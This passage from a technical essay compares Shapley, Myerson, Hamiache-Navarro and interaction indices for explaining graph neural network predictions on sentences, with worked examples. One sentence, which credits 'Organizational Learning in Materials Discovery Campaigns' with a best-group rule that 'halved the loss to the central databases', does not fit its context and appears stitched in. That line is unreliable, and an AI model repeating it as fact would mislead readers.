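In the last row, fairness across the "good"–"bad" link requires "good" to score 0.5 more than "bad", as it does in the second row. Fairness across the other link requires "not" to score 0.4 more than "bad". The three scores must add up to 0.5, so "bad" scores −0.133. This calculation does not use the score of −0.3 for "good" and "not" together.

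The general uniqueness proof works the same way, one link at a time. Once the scores for all smaller graphs are known, each link determines the difference between the scores of the two words it joins, and the component's total then determines the scores themselves. The Shapley value of the rescored game meets both conditions. Removing the link between i and j can change the rescored value only of coalitions that contain both words, so the two words are interchangeable in the part of the game that changes, and by symmetry they receive equal shares of that change.

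### Is it fair to treat "quite" and "good" alike?

Zhang and colleagues considered the Myerson value and rejected it because of its fairness axiom, which requires that breaking a link change the scores of the two words it connects by the same amount. In their example, the link between "quite" and "good" breaks. "Quite" becomes an isolated, neutral word, so its score should change a lot. "Good" is still positive and keeps its other links, so its score should change much less.

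The example is weaker evidence against the Myerson value than it seems. Suppose "good" is worth 0.4, "quite" 0, and "quite good" 0.5. With the link, the Myerson value gives "good" 0.45 and "quite" 0.05. Without it, they get 0.4 and 0. Removing the link therefore lowers both scores by 0.05, which is the whole score for "quite" but only a ninth of the score for "good". The HN value, which Zhang and colleagues prefer, gives the same scores here, because two linked words form a fully connected graph, where the HN value equals the Shapley value. The HN and Myerson values can differ only in larger graphs. The remaining objection is to splitting an interaction equally between a strong word and a weak one, which the Shapley value also does.

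Another reply is to justify the Myerson value without mentioning broken links. Selçuk and Suzuki showed that it is also the only rule with the following four properties:

- Component efficiency, as before.
- Additivity, as for the Shapley value.
- The restricted null player property, which gives a word zero if it never adds anything when it joins other words to form a connected coalition. The comparison is with the summed scores of the pieces it joins.
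- Coalitional fairness, which says that if the score of a single coalition changes, the scores of all its members change equally.

For example, if "bad" and "not" were worth 0.5 together instead of 0.2, each of them would gain 0.05 and "good" would lose 0.1. That seems hard to object to, and the ordinary Shapley value does the same. Bui and colleagues build on these axioms for the Myerson-Taylor index, a version of the Myerson value for groups of words, which they use in their method MAGE.

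I don't think this settles the dispute, because both sets of axioms lead to the same scores. Any rule that satisfies coalitional fairness and the other three properties also satisfies Myerson's fairness, and Bui and colleagues prove that their own index satisfies a generalised form of it. A convincing example of two words whose scores should change unequally would therefore still count against the Myerson value, whichever axioms its defenders derive it from.

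### When the two values agree

If the network already scores every disconnected coalition as the sum of its connected components' scores, rescoring changes nothing, so v^G equals v and the Myerson and Shapley values coincide. In longer sentences, they can also coincide if the effects of several disconnected coalitions cancel. The three-word path has only one disconnected coalition, so the values agree only if its score is exactly the sum of its two words' individual scores.

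Some graph networks meet this condition. A network does so if its readout sums the node vectors, its last layer is linear, v is the class score before the softmax minus its value for an empty graph, and the user deletes absent words. Messages then cannot pass between disconnected pieces, and the readout adds up what each piece contributes. This fits the result of Muschalik and colleagues on linear readouts. The complaint about "good" and "not" does not apply to such a network, because the Shapley value already reflects the graph through v.

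The GraphSST2 classifier, which uses a maximum readout and outputs a probability, doesn't meet the condition. An average readout also fails when words are deleted, because each piece reduces the weight of the others. Feature replacement can break the condition even with a sum readout, because messages still pass through blank nodes.

If the Shapley and Myerson values nearly agree on a sentence, the choice between them hardly matters. If they differ, the network's output for some disconnected coalitions is not the sum of its outputs for their connected parts, and the user has to decide whether to trust that output or the sum.

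Words can also be connected without being able to exchange messages. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their index lets information pass freely within a connected component, however few layers the network has. Two words at opposite ends of a long connected phrase therefore keep their joint score under the Myerson value, even if the network has too few layers to pass a message between them.

### What goes wrong when probabilities are added

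Zhang and colleagues subtract the dataset's average probability from each coalition's probability, so rescoring subtracts it once per component. Suppose the average is 0.5 and a coalition has two components, each with a probability of 0.8. Each component is worth 0.3, so the coalition gets 0.6. No real output can be worth more than 0.5, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the average is subtracted from it.

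The offset can also change the ranking, which it could not do under the Shapley value. If the average rises by c, a coalition's rescored value falls by c times the number of components. In a tree, that number is the number of words in the coalition minus the number of links among them. Each word accounts for one unit, and each link takes one unit back, half from each of its ends. A word with k links in the full graph therefore has its Myerson value lowered by

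$$c\Big(1-\frac{k}{2}\Big)$$

If the average in the three-word game were 0.6 instead of 0.5, "good" would fall from 0.367 to 0.317 and "not" from 0.267 to 0.217, while "bad", with two links, would stay at −0.133. A verb with four links would gain 0.1. So a change in the average, which describes the other sentences in the dataset, can move well-connected words up the ranking even though the network's response to this sentence hasn't changed.

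A better zero point is the network's output when every word is absent. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which assigns credit among AI agents working in teams, defines a rescored game for cases where the empty coalition has a non-zero score. The natural way to rescore is to subtract the empty score from each component's score, sum the differences, and add the empty score back once. The network can produce an empty score if absent words have their features replaced, but not if the words are deleted.

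This removes the dependence on the dataset, but the totals can still be impossible. If the blank sentence has a probability of 0.5, two components at 0.8 each gain 0.3, and adding both gains to 0.5 gives a probability of 1.1. Log probabilities have the same problem, as adding the two gains would imply a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28. The logit difference between the two classes works better. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and adding the two components' logit differences multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The sum is then a possible output, though the network may not produce it.

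*Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* also tries a best-group rule, which gives an unconnected coalition the score of its highest-scoring connected group instead of a sum. This roughly halved the loss to the central databases. The rule would keep the total in range, but it suits sentiment badly because an unconnected "good" and "bad" would be worth 0.4, as if "bad" were not there.

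### C-Shapley and the weights for connected phrases

Explanations of text used a related idea before GStarX. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, linked each word to the next one and scored words using only unbroken runs of text. Their example is a negative review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining". The Shapley value of "not" includes its effect on "It heartwarming", which produces the odd fragment "It not heartwarming". C-Shapley uses the effect of "not" on "heartwarming" instead. If U is a connected set containing word i, the marginal contribution of i to the rest of U gets the weight

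$$\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}$$

To check this against the Myerson value, imagine the words joining in random order. When word i joins, its component is exactly U if the other members of U are already present and all the outside neighbours of U are still absent. With l outside neighbours, the chance of this is

$$\frac{(|U|-1)!\;l!}{(|U|+l)!}$$

Chen and colleagues' formula is the case l = 2, which is right for a run in the middle of a text but wrong for a run that touches either end, and for most connected sets in a branching tree. They state the formula for any graph, but their proof counts only subsequences with two neighbours. Zhang and colleagues pointed out this mistake but made another when simplifying their correction. Their unsimplified expression is right for l > 0, but the simplified version has l in the numerator where it should have l!, so the two agree for one or two neighbours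 and differ for three or more. The weights for a single word are as follows.

| Outside neighbours | Correct weight | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/30 |

Zhang and colleagues checked their version on a three-node path, where l never exceeds two, so they could not have found the error this way. They also define l as the number of links leaving U. In a tree, this equals the number of outside neighbours, but in a molecule with rings, one neighbour can have two links to U.

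To get the Myerson value, the program needs the correct weights and also has to rescore what is left after each removal. Removing "bad" from the three-word path leaves "good" and "not" unconnected, and C-Shapley uses the network's own score for that pair. With the correct weights and the original score of −0.3, "bad" gets 0.10, and the three words' scores add up to 0.733 instead of 0.5. Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that unconnected pieces have additive effects, but under that assumption the Shapley and Myerson values are the same.

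The faulty weights probably had little effect on their main experiments on text, which replaced the formula with a regression over all runs of up to four words. They masked the top-ranked words in 1,000 test texts per dataset and measured the fall in the log-odds of the predicted class. C-Shapley did best by a large margin on Yahoo questions and answers. On news articles, the best methods were C-Shapley and L-Shapley, which uses all subsets of nearby words. On film reviews, L-Shapley did best and C-Shapley slightly worse. None of the classifiers was a GNN, and the graph represented only word order, so the results support using short phrases more than they support the Myerson value on a parse.

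### Calculating it for a whole sentence

A user without a complete table of coalition scores needs to run the network only on connected coalitions. Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, give a formula that needs no other scores:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{C\ni i}\frac{(|C|-1)!\,l_C!}{(|C|+l_C)!}\,v(C)\;-\sum_{C:\,i\in N(C)}\frac{|C|!\,(l_C-1)!}{(|C|+l_C)!}\,v(C)$$

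Both sums run over connected sets C, where N(C) is the set of neighbours outside C and l_C is the number of those neighbours. A connected phrase adds to the scores of its members and subtracts from the scores of its neighbours. Computing the scores for ten words in a chain takes 55 runs of the network instead of 1,023. If nine words all depend on the tenth, it takes 521.

Longer sentences with many branches may need sampling, and rescoring can make sampling harder. In an example from Tarkowski and colleagues, a coalition is worth the square of its size, and four players are linked only to a fifth in the centre. When the central player joins the other four, it contributes 25 − 16 = 9 in the original game but 25 − 4 = 21 after rescoring. The range of possible contributions grows from 8 to 20, so the standard guarantee on sampling error requires about six times as many samples. The best method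 they compared calculated the contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and sampled only coalitions of the sizes in between.

Heidari and Rabusseau instead computed Myerson values from their tensor-network surrogate. On a 14-atom molecule, this took 0.76 seconds, while their exact calculation took 169 seconds. The average cosine similarity with the exact values was 0.965, but they could compare only three molecules. The similarity was 0.912 for the smallest, which had eight atoms.

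## Sharing gains between neighbours with the Hamiache-Navarro value

The Myerson value rescores unconnected coalitions once and then averages over orders as usual. The Hamiache-Navarro (HN) value, named after the game theorists Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro, also does not use the network's scores for unconnected coalitions, but it replaces the averaging with rounds of adjustment. Each round adds to every connected coalition's score a small part of the gains it could make with its neighbours. A word's HN value is the score it has on its own once the scores stop changing.

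### Rounds of adjustment

When a connected coalition S takes in a neighbouring word j, the gain, or surplus, is

$$p(j,S)=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\})$$

If S is a single word, this is simply the interaction between the two words. One round replaces v with an associated game, in which S keeps its own score and adds a fraction τ of its surpluses:

$$v^*_\tau(S)=v(S)+\tau\sum_{j\in N(S)}p(j,S)$$

Here N(S) is the set of neighbours outside S. An unconnected coalition gets the sum of its components' new scores. With τ = 0.1 and links from "good" to "bad" and from "bad" to "not", one round changes the three-word game as follows.

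| Words present | Score before | Surpluses | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.4 | 0 with "bad" | 0.40 |
| "bad" | −0.4 | 0 with "good", 0.6 with "not" | −0.34 |
| "not" | 0 | 0.6 with "bad" | 0.06 |
| "good", "bad" | 0 | 0.5 with "not" | 0.05 |
| "bad", "not" | 0.2 | −0.1 with "good" | 0.19 |
| "good", "not" | −0.3 | unconnected | 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 |
| all three | 0.5 | no neighbours left | 0.50 |

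The −0.3 for "good" and "not" disappears without affecting any other score. The next round starts from the last column, and so on.

| Rounds | "good" | "bad" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.340 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.399 | −0.294 | 0.107 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.384 | −0.163 | 0.252 | 0.473 |
| limit | 0.375 | −0.150 | 0.275 | 0.500 |

The scores add up to the full sentence's 0.5 only in the limit. If τ is small enough, its value affects how fast the scores converge but not their limit. With τ = 0.5, this game happens to reach the limit exactly after two rounds.

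How small τ has to be depends on the graph. *Matrix analysis for associated consistency in cooperative game theory* (Xu, Driessen and Sun, 2006) derives the limit for a complete graph, where every word is linked to every other. It writes one round as a matrix that multiplies the list of coalition scores. Each round leaves some patterns of scores unchanged and multiplies the others by factors of 1 − kτ, with k running from 2 to the number of words n. If τ is below 2/n, these factors all lie between −1 and 1, so repeated rounds shrink the other patterns towards zero.

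### Three axioms

Those unchanging patterns are the inessential games, in which every coalition is worth the sum of its members' separate scores. Navarro (2018), in *Économie des réseaux et jeux coopératifs*, describes them as games in which cooperation creates no surplus. Because no joint gain is left to divide at the end, each word's HN value is its own score in that final game.

The HN value is the only rule that satisfies these three axioms. Associated consistency requires a word's score to be the same in the original and associated games. When a game is inessential, the inessential game axiom gives each word the score it has alone. Continuity requires that when a sequence of games converges, the scores converge to those of the limit game.

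Uniqueness follows from the convergence. The scores stay the same in every round by associated consistency, and they stay the same in the limit by continuity. The limit game is inessential, so each word's score must equal what the word is worth alone in that game.

For a connected sentence, efficiency follows from the axioms, although it isn't one of them. The full sentence has no neighbours, so its score never changes, and in the limit the words' separate scores must add up to it. If the graph is complete, every coalition is connected and every word outside it is a neighbour. The associated game is then the one Xu and colleagues analysed, and the three axioms give the Shapley value.

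Navarro compares an allocation rule's axioms to its instruction manual, because users can learn from them how the rule will behave. Associated consistency is not very helpful for this purpose. The null player axiom specifies what happens to a word that adds nothing, but few users will have a view on whether scores should stay the same after a tenth of every surplus is transferred. The weights that the rule gives to marginal contributions are more informative.

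### The weights on a three-word path

On the three-word path, we can build the sentence from separate words in two ways. "Good" can join "bad" first, with a surplus of p, and "not" can then join that pair with a surplus of r. Or "bad" and "not" can combine first, with a surplus of q, and "good" can then join them with a surplus of s. Both routes start from the same three scores and end at the same final score, so p + r = q + s.

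One round raises the score of "good" by τp and the score of "bad" by τ(p + q). It raises "good" with "bad" by τr and "bad" with "not" by τs. The marginal contributions of "good" therefore change by

- τp when it joins nobody,
- τ(r − p − q) when it joins "bad",
- −τs when it joins both other words.

Now give these three contributions weights α, β and γ that add up to 1, and choose them so that a round never changes the weighted sum. The sum changes by

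$$\tau\big[(\alpha-\beta)p+\beta r-\beta q-\gamma s\big]$$

Since p + r = q + s is the only relation between the surpluses, this is zero in every game only if α − β = β = γ, so the weights must be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the limit, all three marginal contributions of "good" equal its own score, so the weighted sum is its HN value. The contribution of "good" to "not" alone gets a weight of 0 because the rule never uses the network's score for the pair "not" and "good".

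| Value of an end word | Joining nobody | Joining the middle word | Joining the far word | Joining both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Myerson | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| HN | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

For "good", this gives 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.375. Zhang and colleagues justify the smaller last weight by the distance between the two end words.

| | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
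|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Myerson | 0.367 | −0.133 | 0.267 |
| HN | 0.375 | −0.150 | 0.275 |

Almost all of the extra credit for "good" comes from dropping the score of −0.3, which the Myerson value also does. The Hamiache-Navarro and Myerson values never differ by more than 0.017 in this example.

The weights for the middle word, "bad", are stranger. Subtracting the two end words' attributions from the total leaves "bad" with half of its own score plus half of what it adds to "good" and "not" together, where that unconnected pair's score is the sum of the two words' scores. What "bad" adds to "good" alone or to "not" alone gets no weight, although it is directly linked to both. If the network's score for "bad" and "not" rose from 0.2 to 0.5, "not" would gain 0.075, "good" would lose 0.075, and "bad" would gain nothing. Under the Myerson value, "bad" and "not" would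 each gain 0.05. It is hard to see why a higher score for "not bad" should raise the attribution of only one of its two words.

The HN value also fits badly with Zhang and colleagues' reason for preferring it. They expect a broken link to change a well-connected word's score less than the score of a word left isolated. If the link between "good" and "bad" breaks, "good" scores 0.4 and "bad" scores −0.1 under either rule. Compared with the HN scores on the full path, "good" has changed by 0.025 and "bad" by 0.05, so the better-connected word changes twice as much.

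### How credit spreads through a parse tree

The HN value is simpler to describe on a tree. The Myerson value splits a group's interaction equally among the words in the smallest connected piece that contains the group. The HN value splits it among the same words, but unequally. Each word's share is its chance of being the last one left when end words (those with only one link inside the piece) are removed one at a time, at random.

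The reason is associated consistency. If a game is worth 1 only when a whole connected piece is present, then after one round a coalition that lacks just one end word of the piece is worth τ, and the values of the other coalitions stay the same. For this to leave the HN scores unchanged, they must equal the average of the scores for the smaller pieces with one end word removed. *A mean value for games with communication structures* (Hamiache, 2003) used the same kind of averaging in an earlier rule.

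In a three-word chain, the middle word always remains after the first removal, so its share is 1/2 and each end word's is 1/4. Longer chains favour the middle more gradually, with shares of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 for four words. If several words all depend on one verb, the verb is always in the last pair and gets half of any interaction that involves all of them under the HN value. With five dependents, the Myerson value gives it 1/6.

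Hamiache's motive for such rules was economic. When a gain requires all the players, the Myerson value divides it equally, whatever their positions. Hamiache objected to this because he saw a position on a network as a resource and wanted better-connected players to receive more. For example, a trader who controls the only route between two others can charge for access. But having five dependents is not a comparable reason to give a verb half the credit for their joint effect on a sentiment score.

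### How GStarX uses the value

GStarX explains a prediction in the following steps.

1. Run the network on the full graph and note the predicted class.
2. Define v(S) as before, as the probability of that class minus its dataset average.
3. If the graph has at most ten nodes, compute v for every coalition and build H, the matrix that carries out one round with τ = 0.01. Square H repeatedly until it stops changing, multiply the result by the list of coalition scores, and read off the entries for single words.
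4. If the graph is larger, apply step 3 separately to sampled fragments of up to nine nodes, and average each word's scores.
5. Rank the words and keep the highest-scoring ones, up to a chosen fraction of the graph.

Repeated squaring is fast because ten squarings give the same result as 1,024 rounds. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which is smaller than necessary. They chose it to stay below 2/n for graphs of up to 200 nodes, but their matrix never covers more than ten nodes, for which τ could be anything below 0.2.

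The ten-node limit comes from the size of H. Ten words have 1,023 non-empty coalitions, so H has about a million entries. For the 15-node "good-natured" sentence, it would have about a billion. But most of those entries are zero, because a round combines a coalition's score only with the scores of its neighbours and of slightly larger coalitions. A program can therefore apply each round directly to the list of 32,767 scores without storing H.

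On a parse tree, the dataset average in step 2 shifts HN values and Myerson values by the same amount, because both rules split the interaction between two linked words equally.

### What averaging over fragments loses

Zhang and colleagues give no proof that the averaged scores in step 4 keep the properties of the HN value, and a small example shows that they don't. Suppose the limit were two words instead of nine, and the program drew each pair from the three-word game once.

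| Fragment | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good", "bad" | 0.4 | −0.4 | |
| "bad", "not" | | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| "good", "not" | 0.4 | | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Exact HN value | 0.375 | −0.15 | 0.275 |

The averages add up to 0.3 instead of 0.5. More fragments would not help, because each pair is already represented equally and no fragment contains all three words. The averages would be the same if the network scored the full sentence at 0.1 or 0.9.

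GStarX has this problem with every graph of more than ten nodes. It uses the full sentence to determine the predicted class, but the full sentence's probability doesn't otherwise affect the scores. The scores miss any effect that needs ten or more words. They reflect an effect that needs a few scattered words only if a single fragment contains all of those words and the words that connect them.

The averages satisfy two of the three axioms when the set of fragments is fixed and covers every word. In an inessential game, every fragment gives a word the score it has alone, so the average equals that score. Small changes in v produce only small changes in the averages. Associated consistency fails because a round on the full sentence includes surpluses with words outside the fragment. In the example, using the scores after one round with τ = 0.1 changes the average for "bad" from −0.25 to −0.225.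 So the axioms that uniquely determine the HN value don't support the scores GStarX gives to longer sentences, although those scores may still be useful as a heuristic.

### Is this message passing?

Zhang and colleagues argue for using the HN value on graph networks because HN rounds resemble message passing. In both, each node repeatedly adds something from its neighbours to what it already has. They say that for single nodes a round "is exactly" message passing, with τ times the sum of the surpluses as the incoming message.

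This overstates the match. *QGShap* (2025), a paper on explaining graph networks with quantum algorithms, gives a general formula in which the message from one node to another depends on the current vectors of those two nodes. A surplus also depends on the score of the pair, which neither node holds. That score changes each round as the pair collects surpluses from its own neighbours, so the process, unlike a graph network, has to track every connected coalition.

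Message passing and the HN rounds also spread different things for different lengths of time. A three-layer network stops after three steps, while HN rounds continue long enough for credit to cross the whole sentence. The network learns how to combine messages, but H depends only on τ and the graph, so two networks that use the same links in completely different ways would have their credit spread by the same matrix. The effect of message passing on a prediction is already included in v before the first HN round begins.

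Zhang and colleagues add that the rounds preserve locality, so distant nodes affect each other less. Two words do receive less credit for a joint effect when they are far apart. If the effect requires both ends of a five-word chain, each end word gets 1/16 of the credit. But the total is fixed, so the three middle words together get the remaining 7/8.

### Credit for words that only connect

A second constructed game isolates this effect. It has three words in a chain, and its score is 1 if both end words are present and 0 otherwise, so the middle word never changes the score.

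| | End word | Middle word | End word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Myerson | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| HN | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under the HN value, the middle word, which adds nothing, gets as much credit as the two effective words combined. The network gives those two words a score of 1 without the middle word, but they are then unconnected, and neither graph-based rule uses the network's score for an unconnected pair.

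The same thing can happen in a sentence. In the earlier "not a bad" example, the neutral "a" tied with "not" under the Myerson value. Under the HN value, "a" gets 0.3, "not" gets 0.15 and "bad" gets −0.25. If GStarX kept only one of the three words, its explanation would be "a". In a parse that attaches both "not" and "bad" to "way", "way" would take the place of "a".

A linking word deserves some credit if the prediction depends on it. Suppose two end words affect the prediction only together, by exchanging messages, and deleting the middle word stops the exchange. Then the full set is worth 1 and every smaller set is worth 0, so the middle word matters as much as each end word. The Shapley value gives each word 1/3 without using the graph. The HN value gives the middle word 1/2, and the extra share reflects only its position in the graph.

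The credit is misleading when the end words interact through the readout, because their joint effect then remains when the middle word is deleted. It can also mislead when the messages do pass through the middle word's node. If the user blanks that word's features, keeps its links and finds that the effect remains, the effect depends on having a node in that position but not on that particular word. A reader who sees "a" highlighted will probably assume that the word itself mattered. A high HN value next to a Shapley value near zero, computed from the same table, is a good sign that a word's credit comes from the parse.

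Alarcón, Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada (2024) use the same three-player game to criticise the Myerson value in *A new family of solutions for graph-restricted cooperative games*. They argue that in almost any realistic setting an intermediary should receive less than the players who produce the gain, but that existing rules, including the HN value, always give it at least as much. This is not quite true of the HN value. In a five-word chain where the gain requires the first, third and fifth words, the third gets 3/8, while the second and fourth, which are intermediaries, get 1/4 each. But the first and fifth get only 1/16 each, so the criticism still applies to them.

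Their alternative lets a player pass on communication without contributing anything else, much like a word with blank features and intact links. When a gain is divided, such a player counts as a fraction r of an active player. On a connected graph, r = 0 gives the Shapley value and r = 1 gives the Myerson value. With r = 1/10, the middle player in the constructed game gets 1/21 and the others get 10/21 each.

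Applying that rule to the three-word game shows the drawback of giving intermediaries less credit. "Good" scores 0.267, "bad" 0.067 and "not" 0.167, all close to their Shapley values. The interaction of −0.7 between "good" and "not" has to be allocated among the words, and "good" gains under the HN value because half of that interaction goes to "bad". The same transfer gives "a" half of the positive interaction between "not" and "bad".

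## Scoring pairs of words and other uses of the graph

The Shapley, Myerson and HN values all give each word one number, so they have to split the credit for any effect that needs several words, such as negation. In the three-word game, no single number for each word can match the scores of "bad", "not" and "not bad" by addition, because the interaction of 0.6 belongs to the pair.

The other interactions in the game are −0.7 for "good" and "not", 0 for "good" and "bad", and 0.6 for all three words. Splitting each one equally among its words gave "good" a Shapley value of 0.25, but a word that scored 0.25 alone and interacted with nothing would get the same value. The obvious remedy is to report some interactions separately. GraphSHAP-IQ, Muschalik and colleagues' algorithm, already computes them as a step toward the Shapley values. But ten words have 1,013 groups of two or more, so a readable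 explanation has to report only small groups and assign the larger interactions to them in some way.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed a rule for scoring interactions among groups of features up to any chosen size. They argue that negation should appear as an interaction between a word like "not" and the word it modifies, and that a sentiment network needs fixing if no such interaction can be detected.

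The second-order version stops at pairs. A single word keeps the score it has alone. For a pair, the rule starts from the interaction of words i and j when the words in S are already present:

$$\delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

It then draws a random order of all the words, takes S to be the words that come before both i and j, and averages over the orders. With n words, this gives

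$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\delta_{ij}(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

For "bad" and "not", the only other word is "good", which comes first in a third of the orders. The interaction is 0.6 without "good" and 0.5 − 0 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2 with it, so the pair's score is 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.8. This equals the pair's own interaction, 0.6, plus a third of the interaction among all three words, 0.2. Adding the same 0.2 raises the score for "good" and "not" from −0.7 to −0.5, and the score for "good" and "bad" from 0 to 0.2. The six scores add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

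The single-word Shapley values can be recovered from the pair scores. Bui and colleagues prove that splitting each pair's score equally between its two words, then adding each share to the word's own score, gives the Shapley value. For "good", that is 0.4 + (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The separate scores let the reader see that "good" has a strong score of its own and that the loss comes from its pairing with "not".

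Scores from the older Shapley interaction index do not have to add up to the sentence's value. The index gives the three pairs 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 0.8. It also gives the single words their ordinary Shapley values, which sum to the sentence's value of 0.5, so all the scores together total 1.3.

Two words can have a negative pair score because they overlap, even when they are positive together. In the earlier example, "wonderful" and "moving" score 0.4 each and 0.4 together, so their pair score is −0.4. Readers can tell overlap from reversal by checking the pair's joint score, which is 0.4 here and −0.3 for "good" and "not".

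### Should a word's score ignore its context?

Once pairs of words have scores, the axioms of linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the null player, restated for groups, no longer determine a unique rule. Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom, interaction distribution, which keeps an effect that requires a large group of words out of the score of any group below the chosen maximum size. Single words therefore keep their own scores, and the pairs receive everything else.

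Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that a single-word score then doesn't measure the word's effect when other words are present. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person 0 and every pair +0.1, so working together appears to help each pair despite the friction.

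Their alternative, Faith-Shap, chooses the word and pair scores whose sums best match v over all coalitions, weighting the coalitions as KernelSHAP does. It gives each person in the example 0.95 and each pair −0.091. The two rules compare as follows on the three-word game.

| | "good" | "bad" | "not" | "good"–"bad" | "bad"–"not" | "good"–"not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
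| Faith-Shap | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Shapley-Taylor reproduces the single-word values exactly but is off by 0.2 on every two-word coalition, while Faith-Shap is off by 0.1 on all six one- and two-word coalitions. Splitting each pair's score equally between its two words recovers the Shapley values under both rules, so the rules differ in how much of a word's credit they assign to the word alone and how much to its pairs. The choice matters little for a short sentence, but a word's score in isolation becomes a weaker guide as the sentence gets longer.

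Both papers give examples of negation in real text. Dhamdhere and colleagues explained a convolutional network trained on film reviews, and the negation in "won't be disappointed" had an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the network's score. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT classifier on the first two sentences of film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their pair scored 0.818. In another review, "headache" and "instead" were both negative and their pair scored 0.396, but because their effects overlapped. These examples show that pair scores can expose negation, but they were selected and come from models that don't use a parse, so they don't show how often a sentence GNN handles it.

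### The Myerson-Taylor index

Bui and colleagues apply the Shapley-Taylor formula to the Myerson value's rescored game and call the result the Myerson-Taylor index. On the three-word path, the rescored game has an interaction of 0 between "good" and "not" and −0.1 among all three words. The index adds a third of that −0.1 to each pair's own interaction.

| | "good"–"bad" | "bad"–"not" | "good"–"not" |
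|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Myerson-Taylor | −0.033 | 0.567 | −0.033 |

Single words again keep their own scores, and splitting each pair's score between its two words recovers the Myerson values. The negation is still visible, but the conflict between "good" and "not" almost disappears. This is an improvement if the network's output for those two unconnected words is meaningless. But if the readout does combine them in this way, the index hides an interaction that a user might be looking for.

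This is the only index that satisfies the following five axioms. Four are the ones that Selçuk and Suzuki used for the Myerson value, restated for groups: linearity (additivity extended to multiples of a game), component efficiency, coalitional fairness and the restricted null player property, which now also gives zero to every pair that contains a word it covers. The fifth is interaction distribution.

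The restricted null player property guarantees a word zero scores only if the word adds nothing to the connected coalitions as rescored, and a linking word often does add something. In the earlier "not a bad" example, where "a" never affects the network's score, the Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair "not" and "bad" 0.6 and the other two pairs 0. In the rescored game, the whole 0.6 requires all three words, so the Myerson-Taylor index gives each pair 0.2. A reader could not tell from these scores that "not" reverses "bad" and has no effect on "a". This seems a more serious fault than the credit "a" received from the Myerson value, because the index is meant to locate interactions.

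The scores also depend on the zero point. Using raw probabilities instead of subtracting 0.5 raises each word's own score in the three-word game by 0.5 and lowers each linked pair's score by 0.5. The pair "bad" and "not" then scores 0.067 instead of 0.567, so the negation nearly disappears from the explanation.

### How MAGE turns pairs into phrases

MAGE, the explanation method from Bui and colleagues, doesn't show the user a table of pairs. It searches for up to m groups of words that don't overlap, have at most M words in total and are each connected in the graph. Write b_ij for the score of a pair and b_ii for a word's own score. A group S then gets

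$$A(S)=\sum_{i\le j,\;\;i,j\in S}\big[\tau\,b^{+}_{ij}+(1-\tau)\,b^{-}_{ij}\big]$$

where b⁺ keeps only the positive scores and b⁻ only the negative ones. MAGE picks the groups whose values of A, ignoring their signs, have the largest total. With τ = 1 it looks only for support for the prediction. With τ = 0.5, positive and negative scores count equally, and a group can qualify because it pulls strongly against the prediction.

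The search is an integer programme, which a standard solver can handle after some rewriting. Because the search chooses several groups together, it can return two phrases from opposite ends of a sentence without the neutral words between them, which SubgraphX couldn't do in the "lameness" example.

The setting of τ can considerably change which words MAGE selects. Suppose it may pick two words from the three-word game. With τ = 1, "not bad" scores 0.567 and beats any choice that includes "good", because the −0.4 for "bad" alone doesn't count. With τ = 0.5, "not bad" scores only 0.5 × (−0.4 + 0.567) = 0.083. MAGE would select "good" as one group and "bad" as another, worth 0.2 and −0.2, and would still do so if a third word were allowed. The explanation would then show "bad" as evidence against the prediction and leave out the "not" that reverses it. This can happen because groups may be adjacent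 and the objective rewards keeping opposite scores in separate groups.

Bui and colleagues use τ = 0.5 for the negative "breaks its little neck" sentence, and MAGE puts "breaks neck" and the mildly positive "entertaining tricks" in separate groups. The setting works well there because the phrases have opposite effects and neither modifies the other. A negated word, by contrast, should be in the same group as its negation.

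Larger groups are possible but take more computation. On one synthetic dataset, moving from pairs to triples raised the running time from 5 to 57 seconds per graph, and the search became harder because the objective was then cubic.

### GraphEXT and the grouping of the other words

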